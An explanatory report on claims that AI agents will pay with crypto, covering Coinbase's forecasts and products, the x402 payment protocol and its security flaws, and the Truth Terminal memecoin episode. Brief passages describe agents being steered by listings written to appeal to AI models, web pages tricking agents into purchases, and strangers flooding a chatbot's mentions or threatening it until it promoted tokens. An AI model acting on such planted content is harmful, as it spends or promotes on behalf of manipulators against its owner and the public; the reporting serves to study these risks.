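# Crypto industry claims that AI agents will hold wallets and transact autonomously

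## The claim that AI agents will need crypto, and the argument for it

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as websites and paid data services. Some steps cost money, and executives and investors in the cryptocurrency industry argue that agents will pay with crypto because no bank will open an account for a program. The best-known advocate of this view is Brian Armstrong, chief executive of Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange.

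Crypto payments move between addresses on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. Each address has a private key, a secret number that signs transactions, and whoever can use the key can move the funds. A crypto wallet is the software that stores or uses that key. Most plans for agent payments rely on stablecoins, tokens whose issuers try to hold them at the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. The main one here is Circle's USDC, which often moves over Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase built. Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify the person or company behind an account, while PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes a wallet as a pair of cryptographic keys that exists independently of human identity.

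### The forecasts

In an interview from about 2 December 2023 (Decrypt, *Coinbase CEO*, 2023), Armstrong predicted that agents would have to pay for information and for API calls (requests that one program sends to another company's software). He found it hard to imagine them paying one another with Visa and expected them to choose a currency that was digital from the start. By 17 August 2024, he was calling on the industry to act (U.Today, *Coinbase's Brian Armstrong Gives Crucial AI Statement*, 2024). CoinMarketCap's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong* quotes his post saying that "LLMs should have crypto wallets," referring to large language models, the technology inside ChatGPT.

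Two weeks later, on 30 August 2024, Armstrong posted on X that "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets," according to PYMNTS, a payments trade publication. He added that agents could now use USDC on Base to pay people, merchants or other AIs, and he told companies to get their online checkouts ready. Asianet Newsable's *Coinbase CEO Says Banking Rules Aren't Built for AI* reported that he told a Goldman Sachs summit in 2025 that bank rules based on human identity create friction.

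The forecasts grew in 2026. On 9 March, Armstrong wrote that agents making transactions would "very soon" outnumber humans making them. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the rival exchange Binance, predicted that agents would make a million times as many payments as humans and would make them in crypto. Asianet Newsable quoted both men, and FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that they posted on the same day. On 26 July, in a post against the idea that crypto firms should switch to AI, Armstrong forecast that agents would "eventually transact far more per day than all humans combined", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*.

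Armstrong's March forecast was about the number of payers, and Zhao's was about the number of payments. Either number could be high with very little commerce, because one person can start hundreds of agents in an afternoon, and a million payments of a thousandth of a cent each total $10. The July forecast could refer to the number of transactions or to their value. Neither man gave a specific date, and in November 2026 Armstrong described agentic finance as still at an early stage, according to EconoTimes' *Armstrong Says Agentic Finance Could Shape Finance's Future*.

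### The "first AI-to-AI transaction"

Armstrong also wrote in the post of 30 August 2024 that two AI agents had completed a crypto transaction with each other, the first that Coinbase had seen. One agent bought AI tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces, from the other. The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction* described it as a transaction without humans.

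Reports disagree about what the buyer paid with. BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Announces Its First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction on Base Sepolia Network* (2024) reported that the payment was made on Base Sepolia, a practice copy of Base whose tokens have no market value, with tokens from a faucet, a service that gives them out for free. ChainCatcher's *A major step in the fission of AI + blockchain* (2024) gave the same account but cited BeInCrypto, so the two count as one source. The news site CryptoGlobe reported that the payment was in USDC on Base, which would be real money. Bacina (2024) understood Armstrong to mean that the agents had swapped only AI tokens and that stablecoin payments would come later.

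Coinbase's own account does not resolve the conflict. *Empowering AI agents with programmable MPC Wallets* (2024), a Coinbase blog post from 11 September, mentions "the first AI to AI payments" in passing but does not give the network, the amount or the agents' names. It also describes a separate demonstration, in which an agent pays people in Base Sepolia tokens for picking the best of several images, and a reporter may have confused the two. The USDC version is also open to doubt, because Armstrong's sentence about USDC on Base described what agents could now do, and a reader could easily take it for a description of what these two had done.

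The transaction matters less than the headlines implied, because on either account a program signed and sent it, which trading bots had been doing for years. According to ChainCatcher, Coinbase had also created the wallet and put the tokens in it beforehand. Hassan Ahmed, Coinbase's director for Singapore, told Md Nur in *Double-clicking on AI-to-AI crypto transactions with Coinbase* that the wallets let agents execute transactions "while allowing a human to retain control". These were MPC (multi-party computation) wallets, which split the work of signing between several parties so that no single one holds the whole key.

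### The argument, step by step

Written out as premises, Armstrong's case looks like this:

1. Agents will have to pay for things to finish their work.
2. A bank must identify a legal person behind each account, and an agent is not a legal person.
3. A crypto wallet needs only a private key, which software can generate for itself.
4. So agents will pay with crypto.

The first premise is easy to accept. In the August 2024 post, Armstrong listed things agents could not buy: cloud computing from Amazon, articles behind paywalls, advertisements on X, paid data, and a plane ticket. People already buy all of these. But the sellers already accept cards, and an agent can't use USDC to buy from a seller that doesn't accept it. Armstrong advised merchants to prepare their checkouts, implicitly admitting that most had not.

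The second premise is a legal claim, and in the United States it is correct as far as it goes. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain a name, an address and an identification number before it opens an account, plus a date of birth for individuals. The bank must then check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. A customer is, in general, "a person that opens a new account". The eCFR's definition of "person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, a few other bodies and anything else the law recognises as a legal personality, but it does not mention software.

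However, the customer need not be whoever operates the account. *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, which FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau) and the banking regulators issued in 2004 and 2005, covers accounts opened for another person under a power of attorney. The person who opens the account is "merely an agent", and the bank's customer is the named owner. If the owner lacks legal capacity, as a young child does, the customer is the adult who opens the account. Under the definition reproduced by the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, an individual who opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person is also the customer.

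The regulators had lawyers, parents and clubs in mind in 2004, so their document isn't a ruling on language models, but its logic carries over fairly well. The bank has to know who owns the account, and nothing in the identification rule stops that owner from letting a program make the payments. The second premise therefore rules out an agent as the bank's customer but leaves open whether an agent can use a bank account.

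### Holding a key and owning the money

On the third premise, software can create a wallet in a moment without anyone's permission. To show the contrast with banks, ChainCatcher's writer asked how an agent would supply a home address, a phone number and an identity document. A new wallet is empty, though. An agent may earn its first tokens or receive them as a gift, but a person or company earlier bought them with ordinary money, often at an exchange that still required an identity check.

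Armstrong wrote in March 2026 that agents "can own a crypto wallet", which raises a further difficulty. A private key gives control of funds, whereas ownership is a claim that a court will enforce. A bookkeeper with the company card controls money that belongs to the company. An agent with a key is in roughly the same position, except that the bookkeeper can own property and answer for a debt. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, or someone under sanctions, the supplier or the regulator will seek out the person or company that deployed it.

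According to BeInCrypto, Mason Nystrom, a partner at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital, argued in December 2023 that a wallet gives an agent digital property rights. A wallet lets the agent change the ledger, which is useful, but no court enforces the agent's claim. The crypto project Goat Network made a related argument that machines need money of their own because banks and legal contracts serve parties with identities and legal rights, and machines cannot rely on dispute processes. Moving to crypto does not give the agent a dispute process. If anything, the owner loses one, because a cardholder can contest a charge and a finished blockchain transfer has no equivalent.

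### Spending from the owner's account

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. An agent with no account can spend from its owner's account or card, much as an employee books a train on the company's card, so Armstrong's complaint that agents "don't have a credit card" does not show that they need crypto.

Companies now sell this arrangement for agents. Meow, a financial technology firm in San Francisco, opened its business accounts to them in April 2026; it is not a bank, and partner banks hold the deposits, according to Meow's *What is AI agent banking and which platforms support it today*. Its chief executive describes the procedure in *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* (Arvanaghi, 2026). The agent signs up with an email address, fetches the passcode from the user's inbox and submits the details of the business. It then sends a link to the human owner, who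 gives a social security number, a photograph of a driving licence and a selfie to Plaid, an identity-checking service. Once Plaid clears the owner, Meow gives the agent its own access key.

By default, the agent can read balances and prepare payments, but a human must approve each payment. Meow's launch announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), states, "No approval means no movement." Owners can also choose full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without asking, within limits on payment size and recipients.

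The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) says that no human had to initiate any action, but a person has to take a selfie partway through the process. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), published by Archetype, an investor in Meow, is more careful and states, "The agent isn't the legal account holder." The holder is still the human or the company, as US law requires. Everything known about how the product works comes from people with a financial stake in it, but they have no reason to understate the agent's independence on this point. Other firms offer narrower versions. Mastercard began a programme for payments by agents in April 2025, and Slash, a business banking service, lets an agent transact once a person has set up the account.

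Defenders of the crypto argument reasonably reply that an owner's account suits one assistant working for one person. But suppose a company starts ten thousand agents, each of which runs for a few minutes and buys a few cents' worth of data. If they share a card number, one agent that falls for a scam puts the whole credit limit at risk, and the monthly statement will not show which agent bought what. If each agent has its own wallet, the owner can limit its possible loss to fifty cents by loading only that much.

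Conventional finance can copy part of this. Meow gives each agent on an account its own key and permissions, and the owner can cut an agent off immediately by deleting its key. Another company, AgentCard, sells prepaid virtual Visa cards that hold a fixed sum and expire after one purchase, according to Arvanaghi, who is describing a competitor. So an owner can cap each agent's budget without a blockchain. Neither product comes with evidence that it works for ten thousand agents at a time, and neither solves the problem that card fees can exceed the price of a very small purchase. Wallets also create work at that scale, since somebody has to fund ten thousand of them and collect the leftover money afterwards.

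The remaining argument is that crypto is more convenient. Nystrom had argued this from the beginning, calling crypto a "meaningful improvement" on getting agents access to bank accounts or payment processors. Armstrong moved toward the same argument in a July 2026 post, where he repeated the familiar line about bank accounts but also complained that agents could not wait three days for a wire and asked for programmable money in real time. This argument is better than the one about identity, but it is also more vulnerable, because a faster bank transfer or a cheaper card would weaken it.

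### What Coinbase stands to earn

Armstrong's company, Coinbase, sells the kind of wallet he argues AI agents will need. It launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, less than a month before the post of 9 March, as FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) pointed out. In May it added a tool that connects Base wallets to AI services such as Claude, which Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) described as part of a wider push into online commerce. Coinbase has been open about the motive. Its September 2024 blog post cites a goal of bringing a billion users to blockchains and presents tools for AI developers as a way to speed up crypto adoption.

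The income would come from several sources. Circle invests the dollars behind USDC and, under a 2023 agreement, has shared the interest with Coinbase. Coinbase also runs Base, where transactions carry fees, though it waives some to attract users. It also charges for trades, which both agents and people can make.

Interest depends on how much USDC is held in wallets and for how long. At 4 percent a year, $100 earns about one cent a day, however many payments its holder makes. The many tiny payments Zhao predicts would therefore bring Coinbase little on their own, but agents that kept large balances, traded and borrowed would bring much more. In July, Armstrong included trading and raising or borrowing money for new projects in a list of what agents will do.

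The same interest shows in his politics. In January 2026 he withdrew support from a Senate draft of the Clarity Act, a bill on the regulation of digital assets. One of his four objections was that it would eliminate stablecoin rewards, the payments that give customers a reason to keep their balances in tokens such as USDC. Zhao also has a commercial interest in his forecast, since FinTech Weekly reported that Binance was building payment systems for agents too. Coinbase has meanwhile invested some money in the other outcome through its investment arm, Coinbase Ventures, which The Next Web noted is among the backers of Meow.

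## How AgentKit and x402 let software pay, and who controls the money

Coinbase's case for agent payments relies on two tools it built, which can be used separately. AgentKit, a developer toolkit from 2024, lets an AI agent use a crypto wallet. x402, an open protocol that Coinbase released in May 2025, lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin.

### Where AgentKit keeps the key

A person has to set AgentKit up. According to Base's guide, a developer registers with Coinbase for an API key, a credential that identifies the developer's programs, and gets a second key for the language model from OpenAI or a similar company. On its first run, the program requests a wallet from Coinbase. The developer then puts money in the wallet (the guide uses free tokens on the practice network, Base Sepolia), and the agent can check the balance and request transfers. In the guide's words, "your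 agent never touches private keys directly".

Coinbase keeps the keys of its server wallets in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that creates the keys and signs transactions with them. Only a developer with the matching "Wallet Secret" can use a key. Coinbase's product page *Server Wallets* says that the company can't read the keys and describes the wallets as "developer-controlled". The developer can limit the size and rate of transactions and restrict them to approved addresses. AgentKit also accepts wallets from other providers, although Coinbase's *Wallet Management* lists the company's own as the default.

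Armstrong's argument depends on software being able to generate its own private key. Base's *Wallet setup* accepts that an agent could do this but calls it "unsafe", because the key would appear in the agent's conversation, where other systems could log or leak it. Base therefore recommends wallet services that hide the key from the agent. This is sensible engineering, but it means the agent can only request payments, and someone else can revoke its access.

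### What "autonomous" means in Coinbase's products

The marketing claims more autonomy for agents than the design gives them. Base's documentation offers tools for an agent "to operate as an independent economic actor". On 26 October 2024, the Base developer Lincoln Murr introduced Based Agent, a template for building an agent in under three minutes, with the words "The era of Autonomous Onchain Agents is here." Haig reported in *Coinbase Unveils Platform For Deploying AI Agents As Boom Continues* that users had to supply keys from their own Coinbase and OpenAI accounts, then program what the agent could do on the blockchain. Haig mentions no spending cap or approval step, so the agent could presumably make any payment its user had programmed.

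Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026 to let agents spend without a person approving each transaction. The company said agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The agent can spend up to limits the user sets for each session and each transaction. According to Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, the agent again has no access to the private key and signs in with a one-time code sent to an email address. Anyone who controls that inbox can therefore get into the wallet.

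Base MCP, the tool from May that connects Base wallets to assistants such as Claude, is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside tools. It uses the user's existing Base account, so the money belongs to the user. Coinbase told Fortune that the account "travels with you", with the same trades and portfolio in the assistant and in Base's own app. Fortune's article gives no spending limits and does not say whether the user must approve each payment. These details matter because the assistant can access the user's main account.

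Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June. The user connects a Coinbase account, sets spending limits and lets the agent use either a separate portfolio or the main balance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). The user also chooses how independently the agent acts, from making a single recommendation to placing one trade a day for a week or running a strategy alone. Finer controls on trade size, total spending and what the agent may interact with were not ready at launch, but Coinbase said they would come "soon".

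Coinbase also identifies its account holders, so an owner who moves to crypto there still goes through an identity check.

These products can fairly be called "autonomous" in one sense, because they let an agent pay without someone clicking to approve each payment. That is useful to anyone whose agent makes hundreds of small purchases. But Meow lets agents do the same from an ordinary business bank account. In both cases, a person or company owns the money, sets the limits and can withdraw the agent's access.

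### One x402 payment, step by step

Web engineers reserved the status code 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s and then hardly used it. x402 puts it to work. Suppose an agent wants a piece of market data that costs one cent. The sequence below follows the description by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, for a payment on Base:

1. The agent's software requests the data from the seller's server.
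2. The server replies with "402 Payment Required" and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain and the seller's address.
3. The buyer's wallet signs an authorization to move that amount of USDC to that address. The authorization expires, usually soon, and contains a number that the blockchain will accept only once. No money has moved yet.
4. The software repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
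5. The server forwards the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the terms and the buyer's balance.
6. The server prepares the data. The facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
7. Once the facilitator confirms the payment, the server delivers the data.

The facilitator never holds the buyer's money. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so a dishonest facilitator could delay a payment or lie about its status but could not redirect it. Sellers still depend heavily on facilitators. Of about 53,600 servers that Wang and colleagues observed, 93% used only one facilitator, and Coinbase ran the largest.

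The sequence doesn't require an AI agent. A ten-line script that buys the same data every hour would send the same messages. The blockchain record also obscures the buyer, because it lists the facilitator as the transaction's sender. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the facilitator from the payer, whose wallet signs the payment, and from the operator, the person or company that controls the wallet and may control many others.

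As with other blockchain transfers, the buyer can't contest the charge afterwards. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a seller can take the payment and then withhold the data. This risk matters little for a one-cent purchase but much more for a $300 flight.

### Who governs x402

In September 2025, Coinbase announced a foundation for x402 with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. CUNY's *Coinbase and Cloudflare launch x402 Foundation to develop AI payment ecosystem* (2025) described the move as a way to bring in new revenue and quoted a Morningstar analyst who saw it as part of Coinbase's effort to rely less on income from transactions.

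On 2 April 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over the protocol. Coinbase's *x402 Foundation* dates the completed handover to that day, but the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the completion on 14 July, when the new body began work with 40 members. They include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Stripe, several of which have competing systems. Members give up little independence and gain a say in a standard that might succeed.

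The July announcement also describes x402 as supporting "traditional cards" as well as stablecoins. The protocol lets a server request payment and software respond, and crypto is one way to pay. Nearly all x402 payments now use USDC. But if card companies make their own payment method work inside x402, growth in x402 will no longer be evidence that agents need crypto.

### What card fees do to a one-cent purchase

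The best argument for stablecoins here is about price. Stripe, a payments company, charges US merchants a standard 2.9% plus $0.30 for an online card payment, as Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, note. The fixed 30 cents is trivial on a plane ticket and ruinous on a single API call:

| Purchase | Card fee | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---:|---:|
| One API call at $0.01 | $0.30 | about 3,000% |
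| Prepaid balance of $10, good for 1,000 such calls | $0.59 | 5.9% |
| Flight at $300 | $9.00 | 3% |

At this rate, the fee exceeds the price of anything under about 31 cents, so a seller who accepted a card payment for each one-cent call would lose money every time.

The prepaid balance's $0.59 fee comes to about 0.06 cents per call when spread over 1,000 calls. Wang and colleagues put the blockchain network fees at about $202,000 for roughly 120 million x402 transactions, most of them in late 2025, or about a sixth of a cent each. That is far less than 30 cents but nearly three times the prepaid balance's fee per call. On these averages, prepaying by card becomes cheaper once an agent buys a little over 200 one-cent calls from the same seller. The crossover will move with network fees and with what each facilitator charges. Companies already sell API access on prepaid credit for much the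 same reason.

x402 has its clearest advantage when an agent buys a few cheap things from each of many sellers. With prepaid balances, an agent that wanted one call from each of 50 sellers would need 50 accounts and 50 deposits. x402 requires neither. An intermediary could also sell one balance that all 50 accept, but it would have to sign up the sellers, hold the money and pay it out.

Fees become a problem again when payments are smaller still. In the sample authorization that Wang and colleagues print, the price is a tenth of a cent, less than the average network fee. In *A402*, Li, Wang and colleagues propose that the buyer lock up a deposit, a separate system keep a running tally of purchases, and the blockchain record only the final result. This is cheaper because it is again a prepaid balance, but with software instead of the seller guarding the deposit.

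### The competing systems

In a study it commissioned and produced with the blockchain analytics firm Artemis, Visa divides purchases by agents into two kinds. In "macro commerce", an agent buys something for a person, such as a flight or a subscription, at an ordinary price. In "micro commerce", programs frequently pay one another for data or computing, usually well under a dollar at a time. Visa concludes that cards suit macro commerce and stablecoins suit micro commerce.

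The fee table supports leaving expensive purchases to cards, although Visa has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Merchants already pay a 3% fee when a traveller buys a flight by card, and the traveller can dispute the charge.

Two of the rival systems deal mainly with permission to shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed "mandates" that record what the user authorized and what the agent agreed to buy, so a merchant or bank can compare the two. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, lets an agent use a merchant's existing checkout. The agent receives an expiring payment token that works only for a set amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. Visa Intelligent Commerce extends the card network's authorization and fraud checks to purchases that an agent starts. Its companion, the Trusted Agent Protocol, is also a card-based standard.

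The closest rival to x402 is the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, with contributions from Visa. Stripe has also backed x402. In MPP, a server sends a payment challenge, the software sends back a credential, and the server returns a receipt. MPP is structured much like x402, but its designers kept the payment method separate from the start, and it can settle in ordinary currency as well as on a blockchain. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for payments between machines.

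x402 and MPP are in live use, MPP since mid-March 2026. Evidence of use is thinner for the shopping systems. Google, OpenAI and Visa have published designs, but Visa's study gives payment data only for x402 and MPP, and a published specification shows only that a company wants the business. The boundary between the camps is also blurring, since Google has built x402 into AP2 and several card-based protocols are adding stablecoins.

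All of these systems leave open who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Visa notes that if a malicious web page tricks an agent into buying the wrong thing, it isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's provider, the maker of the model or the merchant should be responsible. Card networks at least have a dispute process to adapt, though its designers assumed a human buyer and one identifiable order.

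### What security researchers found

Several teams tested x402 in 2026 and found that companies had often implemented it badly. Wang and colleagues examined 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of the transactions the team observed. Every facilitator broke at least one of the team's eight rules, such as checking that a payment matches the seller's terms and will still be valid at settlement. The 49 violations led to 31 vulnerabilities, most of which could let buyers get goods without paying or could disrupt a seller's service. One vulnerability put a facilitator's own funds at risk. The team confirmed some vulnerabilities directly but classed many as high risk without fully testing them, because a full test could have harmed real businesses.

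The team reported its findings privately to 14 of the 15 operators in January 2026; the other had no practical channel for security reports. By 6 February, Coinbase and two smaller operators, PayAI and Mogami, had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Coinbase's four official software kits for x402, its facilitator, and a live AI service from Thirdweb, a company that sells crypto tools to developers. None of the kits reliably tied a payment to the specific item bought. In one test, the Thirdweb service answered 50 requests but collected payment for only four. The team notified Coinbase in November 2025 and Thirdweb in January 2026. In March, x402's developers added a partial fix for duplicate payments on Solana, another blockchain.

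Ling and colleagues also proved a limit on pricing that no software patch can remove, and that would also apply to a seller that took cards. Many AI models do hidden reasoning before they answer, and the seller pays for that computing. If the price depends only on the visible answer, the same price *P* must cover a cheap run that costs *C*<sub>min</sub> and an expensive one that costs *C*<sub>max</sub>. The buyer of the cheap run pays *P*/*C*<sub>min</sub> times its cost, while the expensive run costs the seller *C*<sub>max</sub>/*P* times what it brings in. The product of these two ratios is *C*<sub>max</sub>/*C*<sub>min</sub>, whatever the price. If the expensive run costs nine times as much as the cheap one, either the buyer pays at least three times what the cheap run costs, or the seller spends at least three times what the expensive run brings in.

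Most of these flaws cost sellers and facilitators money. Buyers face a different risk because their agent may choose a bad seller before any payment begins. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a test in which three language models chose from a catalogue of paid services. They picked a listing written to appeal to AI models about 70% of the time. A spending cap would limit the loss, but a wallet that checks only the amount would approve the payment, because the agent did request it.

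The problem extends beyond crypto. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) mathematically modeled x402, MPP, ACP and AP2 and used a proof tool to look for sequences of valid steps that end in a result the user never authorized. They found 40 new inconsistencies and reported them to the developers, who were still working on several when the paper appeared in September.

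Developers of agent software have been adding their own safeguards. Jin and colleagues studied 376 problem reports from projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found that just over half had received a substantive response. Developers typically fixed payment failures by withholding the service until the money arrived. They fixed authorization failures by moving signing further from the agent and adding permission checks or confirmation steps, which brings back some of the waiting that Coinbase promised to remove.

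## Truth Terminal, Andreessen's bitcoin grant and the GOAT memecoin

Months before Coinbase released x402, the crypto industry had a popular example of an AI with money. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X, and in October 2024 some observers called it the first AI millionaire. Traders had sent it memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no product behind them that people trade because a joke is popular. Armstrong then offered the bot a wallet of its own.

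### How Ayrey built the bot

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, described himself as "not a crypto person at all", according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* In 2024 he set two copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, talking to each other endlessly and published the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. The site collected about 9,000 conversations, according to Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him. In one of them, the models made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that people tricked each other into viewing in the early 2000s.

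Ayrey then made Truth Terminal by taking Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and training it further on his own chats with Claude, hoping to create an AI copy of himself. He told Pirate Wires that a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when something he said made Claude refuse. The result was a crude, attention-seeking version of him that wrote constantly about goatse. He gave it an X account in the summer of 2024.

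The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey had considerable influence over what appeared. A language model can continue any text in many ways. Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he selected among these continuations and steered toward the novel ones. He also chose which posts the bot replied to and filtered out racism, according to the philosopher Seth Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024).

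Ayrey has said he deleted only two posts, both showing the original photograph, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. That count excludes any posts he stopped before publication, and he mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* was therefore wrong to call the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence".

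### Andreessen's grant

On 8 July 2024, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), posted "FREE @truth_terminal". In its reply, quoted by Squiffs, the bot requested $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" (changes to the model) and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. It also proposed a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy.

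The account then posted a bitcoin address, and Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the payment to 9 July. The model had written the request, but Ayrey confirmed that month that he had created the wallet.

In October, after the GOAT memecoin had made the story famous, Andreessen described the payment as an "unconditional research grant" to the bot "and its creator". He said he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none of it, DL News reported. Protos argues that Andreessen knew all along that he was giving money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the robot story for fun. Andreessen's mention of the bot's creator supports at least the first claim.

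A week later, though, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) introduced a podcast episode about "an autonomous chatbot" whose funding had sparked an "ambition to launch its own token". Horowitz and Andreessen's firm, a16z, used more careful language when it gave money itself. In June 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) named Ayrey as the recipient of an a16z grant for work on "semi-autonomous agents".

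Bitcoin made the 2024 grant a better story, but a bank transfer to Ayrey would have paid for the same research.

### The launch and rise of GOAT

In October 2024 the bot began posting about an imaginary species called "Goatseus Maximus". On about 10 October, an anonymous person launched a memecoin named after it, GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had made the coin, and that its creator had tagged Truth Terminal, "which then endorsed it".

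The Information reported that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey, but other people were prompting it heavily. Squiffs describes traders who bought GOAT and then coaxed the bot into discussing it, until it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." Ayrey complained at the time that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation the model offered him advertised a token. He blamed the way it handled mentions from other users.

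An X user then invited the bot to post a Solana address so that people could send it GOAT, and the account did so on 12 October, according to Unchained, a crypto news site. The coin's market value rose quickly:

| Date in 2024 | Market value of GOAT | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Launch, about 10 October | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| 14 October | $150 million | Protos |
| 15 October | $225 million | Protos |
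| 17 October | $278 million, after touching $300 million | DL News |
| 24 October | $711 million | Unchained |

GOAT's market value later peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires. By 23 January 2025 the price was about 32 cents, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). With roughly a billion tokens in existence, that made the total value about $320 million, a quarter of the peak. These figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so they are a poor guide to how much money anyone put in or could take out.

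The bot's posts were only one cause of the rise. On 15 October an X account that shares alarming AI stories wrote that Andreessen's money had helped an AI "escape into the wild" and that the AI had then "spawned" a crypto token. GOAT doubled by the end of that day, DL News reported, as readers wrongly concluded that the AI had created the coin. The price later plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts, according to Lazar. Buyers were evidently paying for the idea of an autonomous AI, so every holder had a reason to exaggerate its autonomy. Ayrey himself held 1.25 million tokens, worth over $800,000 on 25 October, although he said he had kept his investment "deliberately low".

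Truth Terminal became a millionaire on paper on 20 October, when GOAT hit 52 cents and the bot's wallet held about 1.93 million tokens. Four days later, the wallet held $1.4 million in GOAT and about $8 million in other tokens, by Unchained's count. People had sent many of these tokens to advertise them. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the address, where people watching the blockchain would see the coin's name.

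### Armstrong's offer and the RUSSELL trade

On 23 October 2024, Armstrong wrote to the bot on X that it seemed to have a wallet "fully controlled by your (human) creator". He asked if that was accurate and whether it wanted a wallet it controlled itself, so that it could trade and send or receive money. The bot replied that he should first tell everyone about Russell: "Specifically, what is Russell's species?" Armstrong, who has a dog called Russell, ignored the question and repeated the offer, adding, "We might be able to help you set that up."

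The bot also posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet," and asked for help setting one up. Armstrong said he could help but added, "I need to send you some private info," according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*. Ayrey told the bot in the thread who Armstrong was and asked whether it would consider the proposal. The bot had not replied when CryptoSlate published the article.

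Reports differ on whether the bot's "no wallet" post or the offer came first. Unchained puts the post at 11:35 a.m. on Wednesday 23 October, a few minutes before Armstrong's first question. CryptoSlate puts it after the Russell reply. *Crypto Traders Apparently Spam Truth Terminal Into Pumping Coin* (Alpher, 2024) quotes a timeline that puts the Russell reply at 01:35 UTC that day, which was still Tuesday evening in the United States. If Unchained was using New York time, the post came 14 hours after the reply and CryptoSlate's order is correct. The bot would then have been repeating an idea that Armstrong had given it, which language models do readily.

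Armstrong was right about who controlled the wallet, but his offer would have been hard to carry out. Ayrey ran the account, so any private information sent to the bot would have reached him too. Coinbase's later agent wallets would not have given the bot the independence Armstrong described, because they keep the key away from the agent and leave a person in charge.

Traders meanwhile noticed RUSSELL, an obscure memecoin on Base with a dog mascot, and its price jumped. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) traced one buyer who spent $7,500 on the coin two minutes before the bot's reply, sold over the next two hours and made $20,000. The timeline in Alpher's article shows a different address buying 92 seconds before the reply and selling 92 seconds after it.

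Some people suspected that a human had written the post. Ayrey said someone had flooded the bot's mentions with the word "Russell" until the model picked it up. Neither Alpher nor Arkham reports any sign that Ayrey took part in the trade. If Ayrey is right, a stranger had found an easy way to steer the bot on the same day Armstrong offered it control of a wallet.

People also tried to trick the bot into sending them its tokens. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the bot "can only act through Ayrey", so the money was safe because the bot didn't control it. Tricks did work on its posts, however. Pirate Wires reported that the bot once promoted a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

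### What happened to the holdings

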